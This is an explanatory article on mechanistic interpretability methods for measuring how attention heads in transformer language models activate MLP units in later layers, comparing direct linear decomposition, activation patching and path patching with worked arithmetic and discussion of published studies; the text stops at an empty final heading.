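# Measuring how attention heads activate MLP units in later layers

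## How can an attention head affect an MLP unit in a later layer?

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. Each MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes every position separately and contains thousands of units, which many papers call neurons. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs, consists of tracing connections between these components. When a unit responds to something earlier in the text, some head must have brought that information to the unit's position, and the problem is to find out which head did so and how much it contributed to the unit's response.

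The problem arises for most of a model's units. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automatic descriptions of model circuits, sampled 128 units from each layer of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and examined the passages that activated each unit most. The eight preceding tokens explained a unit's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the relevant text was increasingly further back.

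Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, traced connections of this kind in GPT-2 Large. One unit in a late layer promotes the word "number". They found one head that activated this unit when the text concerned a rank, as in "peaked at number one", and another that activated it when the text concerned an identification number, as in "passport number".

How much to trust a finding that an attention head activated an MLP unit in a later layer depends on what "activated" means and how it was measured. Researchers can split the unit's input into a sum of contributions (direct linear decomposition), replace one head's signal and rerun the model (path patching), or use gradients to estimate the effect of that replacement (attribution patching). All three methods start from the same few equations.

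### From the head's output to the unit's activation

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector that represents that token). Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output vector to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.

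A head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the stream at each position it can see by a value matrix V, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by an output matrix O:

h = Σⱼ αⱼ O V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the (rescaled) stream at position j, and αⱼ is the attention weight on that position. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head computes them by comparing the current position with each of the others. Most code stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies once by a large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running the heads separately and adding their outputs, so we can speak of the vector that a single head wrote.

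Before an MLP layer reads the stream, the model rescales it. GPT-2 uses layer norm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that every step except the division is a fixed operation after training, so one can absorb it into the neighbouring weights. Llama 3 uses RMS norm, which leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both cases, the divisor, or normaliser, is the only part of the operation that changes from prompt to prompt.

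A unit has an input weight vector w and a bias b. With r for the residual stream and s for the normaliser, it computes

p = (w · r) / s + b

activation = GELU(p)

and then adds its activation, times an output weight vector, back to the stream. The number p is the pre-activation. GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) is the function p × Φ(p), where Φ(p) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below p. For large positive inputs it returns nearly the input itself: GELU(3) is 2.996. For large negative inputs it returns nearly zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17. Some implementations compute it exactly and others use an approximation built on the tanh function; according to *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the GPT-NeoX code does the former and GPT-Neo the latter. The choice hardly matters for attribution. At an input of 1.2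 the two differ by about 0.0002.

Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, have gated units instead, usually of the type called SwiGLU. A gated unit has two input weight vectors, g and u, and multiplies two readings of the stream:

activation = SiLU(g · r / s) × (u · r / s)

SiLU, the input times its logistic sigmoid, is similar to GELU. A head can affect a gated unit through the gate or through the second factor, but whatever it adds along u has little effect while the gate is near zero. A gated unit also has no single pre-activation to split up. Because the second factor can be negative, a gated unit can respond strongly with a large negative value. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the units in its Llama circuits with a plus or a minus. A head that "activates" a unit with a minus sign pushes its value down.

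### Which MLP layers a head can reach

A head can affect only what the model computes after it, and models differ in what comes after. GPT-2 runs the attention layer and the MLP layer of each block in sequence:

y = x + Attention(LN₁(x)), then y + MLP(LN₂(y))

LN stands for layer norm. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces this order from nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of GPT-2. The MLP in block 5 receives the output of the heads in block 5, so a "later layer" includes the MLP in the head's own block. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) works within one block, computing what first-layer heads contribute to units in the first MLP layer.

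Other models compute the two in parallel. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, give the formula

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + MLP(LN₂(x))

in which the MLP sees x before the heads of the same block have added anything. They did this for speed; an earlier codebase had gained 15 per cent in throughput from it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, adopted the arrangement for a whole family of research models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia, then, a head in block 5 can reach MLP units only from block 6 onwards.

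Neo and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia with a single formula that scores every head in the unit's own layer or an earlier one. This is right for GPT-2, but in Pythia, heads have no connection to MLP units in the same layer, and the formula as printed scores those pairs too. The name of a model's codebase doesn't show whether same-layer heads and units are connected. For example, the models with rotary position embeddings in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* use the GPT-NeoX code with the parallel option switched off.

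### What "the head activates the unit" can mean

Neo and colleagues say that a head activates a unit when the head's output has a high dot product with the unit's input weights. This is a claim about how much the head adds to the unit's input. One run of the model is enough to check it, but it doesn't tell us what the unit would have done without the head.

On a causal reading, "a head activates a unit" means that the unit's activation would change if the head had written something else. A head can make a large positive contribution to a unit's pre-activation without activating it in this sense. Suppose the other components put the pre-activation at −6 and the head adds 2. GELU is practically zero at both −6 and −4, so removing the head's contribution would barely change the activation.

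Causal experiments, known as activation patching, replace a component's output, rerun the model and measure the change. Most studies measure the change in the model's predictions, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that one can also measure the activation of a key unit. In the guide's toy example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer, which needs both words, promotes "Prize". If one runs the model on the correct prompt but replaces the head's output with its output on random words, the unit does not activate. If one runs the model on random words and inserts the head's output from the correct prompt, the unit still does not activate, because "Peace" is missing. The head is necessary but not sufficient for the unit's response, so the effect of replacing its output depends on which run one starts from.

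The phrase can also mean that the head influences the next-token prediction through this unit. The unit is then a mediator, in the sense used in causal mediation analysis. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They changed "nurse" to "man" and measured the change in the odds of "he" versus "she". To find what a single unit or head transmits, they kept the original prompt and set only that component to the value it takes under the changed prompt.

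A head can strongly activate a unit without having much effect on the output. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of vision-language models, rejects ranking units by activation because a highly active unit may be inhibitory, or may write information that later attention layers filter out. Later components can also make up for the loss of a head. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three heads in GPT-2 small that help to name the right person in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, 2.57 on the logit scale (the raw scores behind the probabilities), changed by only 0.28. Eight backup heads had taken over, so the three heads would have looked unimportant if judged by the output alone.

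A ranking of heads by their contributions to the pre-activation can differ completely from a ranking by their effects on the output, and both can be right. Disagreement between two methods is therefore only informative if both measure the same thing.

### Direct and indirect paths

Each attention head has a direct path to every later MLP unit at the same token position, because the head adds its vector to the residual stream and the unit takes the residual stream as input. The head has no direct path to units at other positions. For example, what a head writes at the fifth token can reach a unit at the ninth only if a later head carries it there.

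An indirect path passes through at least one other head or MLP layer. An MLP layer in between may take the head's vector as input and change its own output in response. A later head may copy the vector onwards, or may change which positions it attends to. The number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers in between. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 blocks of 12 heads. Two attention layers and two MLP layers lie between a head in block 10 and an MLP unit in block 12. A signal can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer at each attention layer, and can pass through or skip each MLP layer. That makes 13 × 13 × 2 × 2 = 676 routes, including the direct one, even with each MLP layer counted as one component and token positions ignored.

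Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical under ordinary activation patching. Component A may affect C only via B, or A may affect C directly while B also reads A and amplifies or partly cancels the signal. Ordinary patching replaces A's output for everything downstream, so it measures the total effect in both cases. One can tell them apart only by restricting the replacement to chosen paths.

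The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines a direct effect as the effect that remains when all intermediate variables are held constant. Indirect effects can't be isolated this way, because no setting of the intermediate variables blocks the direct link. Pearl therefore switched off paths instead of fixing variables, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to neural networks.

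A direct effect can also depend on the values at which the other variables are held constant. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and benefits from the treatment only when taking aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it helps if aspirin is held at a normal dose. In a linear system, the direct effect is the same whatever the values. A transformer is not linear, so a head's direct effect on a unit depends on the other components' outputs.

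For the same reason, direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that they approximately did in their gender experiments, and called this surprising. They also note that researchers can run the same prompt through a neural network with and without the intervention, an advantage over medical research, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

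### The baseline

Any statement about a head's effect depends on a baseline, which is something else the head might have written. The simplest baseline is zero, as if the head had written nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Later layers have trained alongside a head that always writes something. The usual alternatives are the head's average output over a set of texts or its output on a contrasting prompt. Another is the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

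The choice of baseline changes what is measured. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. Suppose a head adds 2 to a unit's input on the current prompt and 1.5 on average. Its contribution is 2 relative to zero and 0.5 relative to its average. The first figure measures how much the unit depends on the head overall, and the second measures how much of that is due to this particular prompt.

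Using a contrasting prompt narrows the question further, to what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "The Colosseum is in" with a prompt about a different landmark to find the components that deal with the landmark, and with an Italian version to find those that deal with the language. A head that behaves the same on both prompts scores zero, even if it contributes a lot to the unit on each. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer contrasting prompts, partly because the model does produce the substituted values, but the result holds only for the contrast chosen.

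### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows these differences. Its residual stream has four dimensions, and it uses RMS norm with no learned gain. At the position we consider, the embedding contributes nothing, and two heads, A and B, write to the stream. A unit M, in an MLP layer between A and the target, reads only the first coordinate of A's output. It subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. M has no normaliser, to keep the arithmetic simple.

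| Component | What it writes to the stream |
|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Head B | (0, 4, 0, 0) |
| Unit M, ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (3, 4, 0, 0) |

The target unit has input weight vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and zero bias, so it reads the first axis. The normaliser is the root mean square of the four entries, √((9 + 16) / 4) = 2.5. The pre-activation is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, and the activation is GELU(1.2) = 1.062. The baseline for each head is zero.

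Head A affects the target both directly and through M, which amplifies A's signal. If A wrote nothing, M would write nothing either. Head B writes nothing along the axis that the target reads, but it contributes 16 of the 25 in the sum of squares under the normaliser's square root.

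## How much does each head add directly to the unit's input?

Because the residual stream is a sum, its dot product with a unit's input weights is a sum too, and the unit's pre-activation splits exactly into one term for each component that wrote to the stream:

p = (w · r) / s + b = Σₖ (w · cₖ) / s + b

Here cₖ is the vector that component k (the embedding, a head or an MLP layer) wrote at the unit's position, and (w · cₖ) / s is that component's contribution to the unit's input. This method is called direct linear decomposition. It takes a single run of the model to record the components' outputs and the normaliser.

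In the worked example, where the normaliser is 2.5, head A wrote 2 along the coordinate that the target unit reads, so it contributes 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Unit M contributes 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, and head B contributes 0. The three contributions add up to the target unit's pre-activation of 1.2.

In GPT-2, the terms add up to the unit's input only after the fixed steps of layer norm are absorbed into the unit's weights w and bias b. This means adding w · β to b, where β is layer norm's learned bias, then multiplying w entry by entry by the learned gain γ and subtracting the mean of the resulting entries from each of them. The simple formula then holds with the new w and b. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, makes these changes automatically when it loads a model, as *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* notes. Anyone who uses the original weights has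 to make them by hand. GPT-2's attention and MLP layers also have output biases, which add the same vector on every prompt. These biases belong to no single head, so they need a separate term in the sum.

Gated units are harder to split among heads. Each of a gated unit's two readings of the stream splits into contributions in the same way, but the activation is a product, and there is no unique way to divide a product among components that influenced both factors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a method for attributing a model's output to its parts. Along one path, the method holds the gate at its observed value, which makes the unit linear in the second reading. Along the other, it replaces the gate's nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. It then combines the two paths with weights that sum to one. A head's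 share of a gated unit is therefore partly a matter of convention, because it depends on the choice of weights.

### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

A head's output is itself a sum, over the tokens it attends to. Putting the formula for the head's output into the formula for its contribution gives

contribution of the head = Σⱼ αⱼ (w · O V xⱼ) / s

Each term is the amount that the head brought to the unit from token j. Suppose that head A in the worked example attends to three tokens:

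| Source token | Attention weight | First coordinate of O V x | Contribution to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.2 | −2 | −0.16 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.80 |

The token with the most attention contributes nothing to the unit's input, and the third token reduces it. Looking only at attention weights would have led to the wrong conclusion about where the input came from.

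Many heads put a lot of attention on the first token but copy almost nothing from it. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced GPT-2 small's predictions back to the input tokens. When they divided each head's credit among the tokens according to attention weight alone, the first token was the most important on 32 per cent of prompts in the task of naming the right person. When they also took into account what the head had copied from each token, the first token was never the most important.

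Rearranging the formula shows what the unit responds to through a given head. The number w · O V xⱼ equals (VᵀOᵀw) · xⱼ, where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. The vector VᵀOᵀw depends only on the weights and acts as a set of input weights for the unit at the source token. If the head attends to that token, anything in xⱼ that points along this vector raises the unit's pre-activation. Since the stream at the source token is also a sum, one can repeat the procedure to find which earlier components wrote along the vector.

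The split treats the attention weights as given, so it accounts for what the head carried from each token but not for why the head attended to that token. If a component caused the head to attend to the second token but wrote nothing that the head then copied, the split assigns that component no contribution.

### Scoring heads across many prompts

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) used these dot products to find which layers activate the MLP units that matter for factual answers. For each question, they took the 100 units that most increased the probability of the right answer, and ranked the earlier layers by the dot product of their outputs with the units' input weights. In GPT-2 Large, attention layers 17, 19, 22 and 26 were among the top five for languages, capitals and countries. For colours and numbers, an MLP layer ranked first.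 They also ran the method on Llama-7B, whose units are gated, although their formula gives each unit only one input weight vector.

Their results are for whole layers. Neo and colleagues seem to have been the first to apply the dot product systematically to individual heads. They began with units whose function is easy to name, which they call next-token neurons. The output weights of a next-token neuron point along the embedding of one token, so the neuron promotes that token when it activates. To find these neurons, they took the dot product of each unit's output weights with every token embedding and used the highest value as the unit's score. They then selected the 40 highest-scoring units in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

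They then ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and kept the 20 that activated each unit most strongly, choosing a separate 20 for each unit. They cut text from the start of each prompt as long as the unit kept at least 80 per cent of its activation, and discarded prompts that were still longer than 100 tokens. For each remaining prompt, they scored every head by the dot product of its output with the unit's input weights. They called a head active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

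The interesting heads were active on only some of a unit's prompts. For example, one head for the "as" unit was active on "as early as" and "as high as", but inactive on "such as" and "so long as". Neo and colleagues selected heads that were active on 25 to 75 per cent of a unit's prompts, and asked GPT-4 to describe how the prompts where the head was active differed from those where it was inactive. To test the description, they gave it to GPT-4 with ten new prompts and asked it to predict which ones the head would be active on.

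The average score for these predictions was 0.575, where guessing scores about 0.5. It was 0.571 with 10 prompts per unit instead of 20, and 0.565 with 30. Some descriptions scored much higher. One head activated the unit for "together" when a sentence began with "Taken together", and another activated the unit for "only" in phrases like "for reference purposes only". Randomly chosen units in the same layers tended to score lower. The smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models also had average scores above the random baseline. But GPT-4 consistently failed to explain heads that were active when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase. The phrase was different in each prompt, so GPT-4 found no common content and gave vague explanations about complex contexts.

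Finally, they set individual heads' outputs to zero. The probability of the unit's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on those where it was inactive. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, gave p = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 Small, 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ for Medium and 2.1 × 10⁻²³ for Large.

### How much these scores show

Neo and colleagues use a dot product that leaves out the normaliser. All heads on a given prompt share the same normaliser at the unit's position, so dividing by it changes neither their order nor which of them lie two standard deviations above the mean for that prompt. The omission does matter when comparing scores across prompts, because a score of 4 is a contribution of 2 if the normaliser is 2, and of 1 if it is 4. Leaving out the gain could matter more. The formula doesn't specify whether the unit's input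 weights include it, and if they don't, even the order of heads on a single prompt may be wrong.

The threshold is relative, so a head can count as active on a prompt where no head contributes much. It also counts only heads that increase the unit's input, so a head that strongly suppresses the unit in some contexts would never count as active, although it may explain just as much about when the unit responds.

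Neo and colleagues also define the explanation score inconsistently. The text describes it as the average of the true positive rate (the share of active prompts that GPT-4 recognised) and the true negative rate. But the printed formula divides the correct "active" predictions by all "active" predictions, which is precision, and does the same for the "inactive" predictions. Suppose five of the ten test prompts are active, and GPT-4 recognises one of them and calls the other nine prompts inactive. The formula gives a score of (1/1 + 5/9) / 2 = 0.78, while the description in the text gives (1/5 + 5/5) / 2 = 0.6.

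If GPT-4 put all ten prompts in one class, the score used only the half of the formula that could still be computed. A description that led GPT-4 to call every prompt active would therefore score 0.9 if nine of the ten were active. Guessing gives about 0.5 on average under either definition as long as both classes occur, so a mean of 0.575 shows only a little predictive value. The individual examples are better evidence than the average that some heads respond to recognisable contexts.

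The ablation test is the only causal evidence in the study, and it doesn't measure the unit's activation. The probability of "as" might fall because the "as" unit activates less, because other units activate less, or because the head no longer promotes "as" directly. Recording the unit's activation in the same runs would have tested more directly whether the head activates it.

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in probability were also small, and suggest that this was because similar heads were active in the same contexts or backup heads took over. The tiny p-values are consistent with small changes, since a p-value measures how confidently one can tell two distributions apart, and with enough data it can be tiny even when the difference has no practical importance.

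### Predicting contributions from the weights

Neo and colleagues needed thousands of prompts to find out when each unit responds. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson examines how much one can work out from the model's weights alone. Much can be worked out for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, because the stream at each source token contains only the token and position embeddings, so what a head copies from a given token is nearly fixed in advance. The attention weights are harder to determine in advance because they depend on the whole text.

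An attention weight is a fraction. Its numerator depends on the token being attended to, that token's position and the current token, and its denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the tokens the head can attend to. Six of the twelve first-layer heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. For these heads the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it stays fairly stable as the text changes. Gibson measured the denominators on one ordinary "calibration text" and used them for all other texts. The heads' combined contribution to a unit then becomes a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens, in which each vocabulary item has a fixed value for each unit.

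This requires several approximations. One separates the effect of a token's identity from the effect of its position, which layer norm mixes. The resulting attention patterns typically put about 5 per cent of the attention on different positions from the true patterns. The resulting error in a head's contribution can't exceed 5 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest values that any token in the text would contribute if it received all the head's attention. The actual error should be well below that limit for a unit that collects small amounts from many tokens.

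Gibson then looked for units to which at least 20 vocabulary items make a large contribution, positive or negative, setting the threshold for "large" so that at least 100 units qualified. Many had a clear theme. Unit 704, for example, separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest values belong to tokens such as "UK", "favour", "centre" and "organisation", and its lowest to "color", "center", "defense" and "Texas". The unit had not activated on the calibration text, so this finding came from the weights alone. Other units responded to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

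To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and computed the six heads' true contributions, with the current token always set to "the". The median correlation between predicted and true contributions was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14 per cent. The method did worse on texts with an unusual proportion of common function words, because this shifts the denominators. For example, it systematically underestimated contributions on a passage from the Bible.

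This is good evidence that the approximation recovers the linear sum. It doesn't test how removing the heads would affect the unit, but the linear sum and the effect of removal differ less in the first layer than elsewhere, because no other layer lies between these heads and the unit and the direct path is the only one. Deeper in the model, the stream at each source token already contains information from other tokens, and the values are no longer fixed. Gibson's method also relies on GPT-2 encoding position by adding a vector to each embedding. Many newer models instead rotate the heads' internal vectors, which makes position harder to separate from content.

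*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) applies the same decomposition to deeper layers by replacing the MLP units with those of a transcoder. A transcoder is a much wider MLP layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than ordinary units. Each has an input weight vector, so the formula for splitting a head's contribution by source token still applies. The features use ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the contributions to an active feature add up to its activation, apart from the bias.

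Dunefsky and colleagues used this to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They found that head 1 in layer 9 carries information about the first year to features in MLP layer 10. Using only the weights, they found that two-digit numbers were among the inputs those features respond to most strongly through that head.

However, the sum describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model. One feature had an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. Most of the difference was gone, so decomposing the replacement would not have explained how the original model distinguished the two sentences.

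### What an exact sum says about cause

A head's contribution is its direct effect on the unit's pre-activation, relative to a baseline of zero and with the normaliser frozen. Subtracting the head's vector from the stream at the unit's input, while keeping the normaliser and all other components' outputs fixed, changes the pre-activation by exactly that contribution. In the worked example, removing head A's vector in this way lowers the pre-activation from 1.2 to 0.4.

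We can't tell from the sum what would happen if the head had written something else. In the example, unit M contributes 0.4, but only because head A activated it. The decomposition assigns that 0.4 to M but doesn't show where M got its input. Jantsch and colleagues make the same objection to direct logit attribution, which splits the model's output scores among components in the same way. They argue that it misses effects that pass through later layers, so it is least informative about early components.

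The terms add up exactly because of how the architecture adds vectors. They would do so even in an untrained network, so the exact sum is not evidence for a causal reading. The terms also can't be treated as ordinary shares, because some can be negative. Contributions of 10, −9 and 0.2 add up to 1.2, but it would be misleading to say that the first component supplied 833 per cent of the unit's input.

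Chen and colleagues tested whether large contributions tend to go with large effects in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each component by the combined size of its contributions to the units in all later MLP layers. They then subtracted the component's vector from the input of those layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality averaged between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but they tested only five components per layer, chosen to have widely differing scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test also measured each component's influence on all MLP units together, so it doesn't show that the ranking of heads for any one unit is right.

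On specific tasks, the agreement was looser. Chen and colleagues compared prompts in which GPT-2 small has to name the right person with control prompts in which no name is repeated. They traced contributions to the attention heads that earlier patching experiments had shown to matter for the task. In layers 2 to 6, the components that those experiments had identified as inputs to these heads appeared among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Components in layer 0 ranked near the top on the task prompts, but they contributed about as much on the control prompts, so they behaved like a bias term.

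The same thing happened with MLP layers as receivers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used path patching to identify six heads that MLP layer 8 relies on in the task of predicting a later year. Chen and colleagues ranked all 74 components that feed this layer, weighting each contribution by how much the receiving unit mattered to the layer's output. The highest-ranked of the six heads came 10th and the lowest came 44th. With layer-0 components removed, they came 2nd and 31st out of 60. Components that contribute on every prompt therefore accounted for much of the disagreement for the highest-ranked head, but they don't explain why the lowest-ranked head came so far down. Chen and colleagues also had no matched control prompts for this task to separate constant contributions from task-specific ones.

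## What happens to the unit when one head's signal is replaced?

A head's direct contribution is what it added to the unit's input in one run. Finding out how the unit would have responded to a different output from the head requires replacing that output and rerunning the model. Ordinary activation patching measures the replacement's total effect on the unit through both direct and indirect paths, while path patching lets the replacement reach the unit only along chosen paths.

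Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small names the right person in sentences about Mary, John and a drink. Working backwards from the model's output, they traced a circuit of 26 attention heads. The receivers in their experiments were the inputs of other heads or the final residual stream, never MLP units, but the procedure needs little change for a unit:

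1. Run the model on the original prompt. Store the output of every head and MLP layer, and the unit's activation.
2. Run the model on a contrasting prompt and store what the sender head writes there. (With a baseline of zero, this run is unnecessary.)
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by the one from step 2. Hold every other component before the unit at its stored value, and let the unit compute its pre-activation and activation from the changed stream.
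4. Either compare the new activation with the original one, or run the original prompt once more with the unit set to its new activation and measure the change in the model's prediction.

The first option in step 4 measures whether the head activates the unit, and the second measures whether the head influences the prediction through it. Wang and colleagues always used the second, averaging the change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

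An easy way to check the code is to replace a head's output with its own stored output, which should change nothing. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports this check for 320 galaxies, and the model's predictions were exactly the same.

When everything except the sender is frozen, step 3 reduces to one line of arithmetic. If the head wrote h in the original run and h′ is the baseline, the unit's new pre-activation is

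p′ = w · (r − h + h′) / s′ + b

where s′ is the normaliser of the changed stream. In the worked example, setting head A's output to zero on the direct path changes the stream from (3, 4, 0, 0) to (1, 4, 0, 0). The new normaliser is √((1 + 16) / 4) = 2.062, so the pre-activation is 1 / 2.062 = 0.485 and the activation is GELU(0.485) = 0.333. The pre-activation has fallen by 0.715 and the activation by 0.729. The fall of 0.715 is smaller than head A's direct contribution of 0.8 because removing the head's vector also shrinks the normaliser.

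### Which components to freeze

Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but let the MLP layers between the sender and receiver recompute. They were studying how heads affect one another, and they counted a path as direct if it passed through no other head, even if it passed through MLP layers.

Whether the units in between recompute makes a large difference in the worked example. If unit M recomputes after head A's output is set to zero, M also falls to zero, and the target's pre-activation drops by the full 1.2 instead of 0.715. In a deeper model, the two versions can measure almost entirely different things. A head in block 3 of GPT-2 has seven MLP layers between it and a unit in block 10. A signal can pass through or skip each layer, which gives 2⁷ = 128 routes, and Wang and colleagues count all of them as one direct effect.

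Path patching can either freeze the MLP layers between the head and the receiver or let them recompute. Both choices are valid, but a paper that says only "path patching" doesn't specify which one it used. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) presents the general algorithm as freezing every later component except the receivers, but reports that its own experiments on GPT-2 Medium followed Wang and colleagues in letting the MLP layers recompute. Freezing the MLP layers is the more natural choice for a connection between a head and an MLP unit, since the MLP layers in between consist of units just like the receiver. It is also the version that can be compared with the direct linear decomposition.

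### Patching any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned the procedure into a general method for testing claims about paths. They treat the model as a graph and copy every component that feeds more than one later component, so that each copy feeds only one. This step, which they call Treeify, gives each path from the input to the output its own copy of the input, so one can run some paths on the original prompt and others on the contrasting prompt. In the worked example, head A feeds both M and the target unit, so it gets two copies. Replacing only the copy that feeds the target unit directly gives A's direct effect.

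A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths assumed to matter. To test it, researchers give all the *other* paths the contrasting prompt and measure how far the output moves, averaged over many pairs of prompts. The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of this average to the average change when every path gets the contrasting prompt. The output can be any number the model computes, such as a single unit's activation.

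All the replaced paths take their values from the same contrasting prompt. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs. Using one contrasting prompt gives an average the model might really produce, rather than a blend of three prompts that probably corresponds to no text.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer model without MLP layers, where two heads continue phrases that have occurred before. The standard account of how such heads work explained only 28.2 per cent of their effect. Adding paths over several rounds raised this to 73.5 per cent. Even a high percentage wouldn't show that the list of paths is complete. If an outcome depends on a majority of many components, any majority is enough to reproduce it, and the remaining components look unimportant.

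### The baseline decides what is being asked

The effect measured by patching can range from none to complete, depending on the baseline. Here is the direct path from head A to the target unit again, with four different replacements. The last three assume that A writes 1.5 on average, 2 on one contrasting prompt and −1 on another.

| Baseline | First coordinate of A's output | New pre-activation | Fall in activation |
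|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.060 | 0.155 |
| First contrasting prompt | 2 | 1.200 | 0 |
| Second contrasting prompt | −1 | 0 | 1.062 |

Even an average depends on which inputs are averaged. When Wang and colleagues removed heads from the model, they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. In every sentence they were studying, a name occurs twice, so an average over those sentences would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task. They averaged only within the same sentence template, so that the grammatical information at each position stayed the same. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed averages separately for each token position, from 20,000 samples.

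In an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whether a head appeared to matter depended on what replaced its output. They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", with numbers from 0 to 100, and the model continued with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. They then replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt whose number they had corrupted with random noise. This lowered the figure to 82.5 per cent for a head in layer 5 and 83.9 per cent for one in layer 6. When they instead used the heads' outputs on a prompt with a *different* number, the figures were almost unchanged, at 88.0 and 88.3 per cent. They suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the token is a number, information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. Using a different number is therefore better for finding heads that transmit the number's value,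 while noise is better for finding all the heads that react to the number.

Removing a head and replacing its output with its output from another prompt can also give different results about whether the head could activate a unit. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is −1 on the original prompt and two heads contribute −0.5 each. Removing either head leaves the pre-activation at −0.5, so neither seems able to make it positive. But if either head would contribute +1 on the other prompt, swapping in that output alone raises the pre-activation to +0.5. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised one-block model. The effect of removal depends on a component's contribution on one prompt, while the effect of swapping depends on how that contribution differs between two prompts, and neither effect limits the other.

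Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring an unfamiliar circuit by comparing prompts that differ in one small respect, and confirming a circuit by varying everything the proposed explanation mentions. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the outcome of such experiments depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, which studies often leave implicit.

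### States the model never meets

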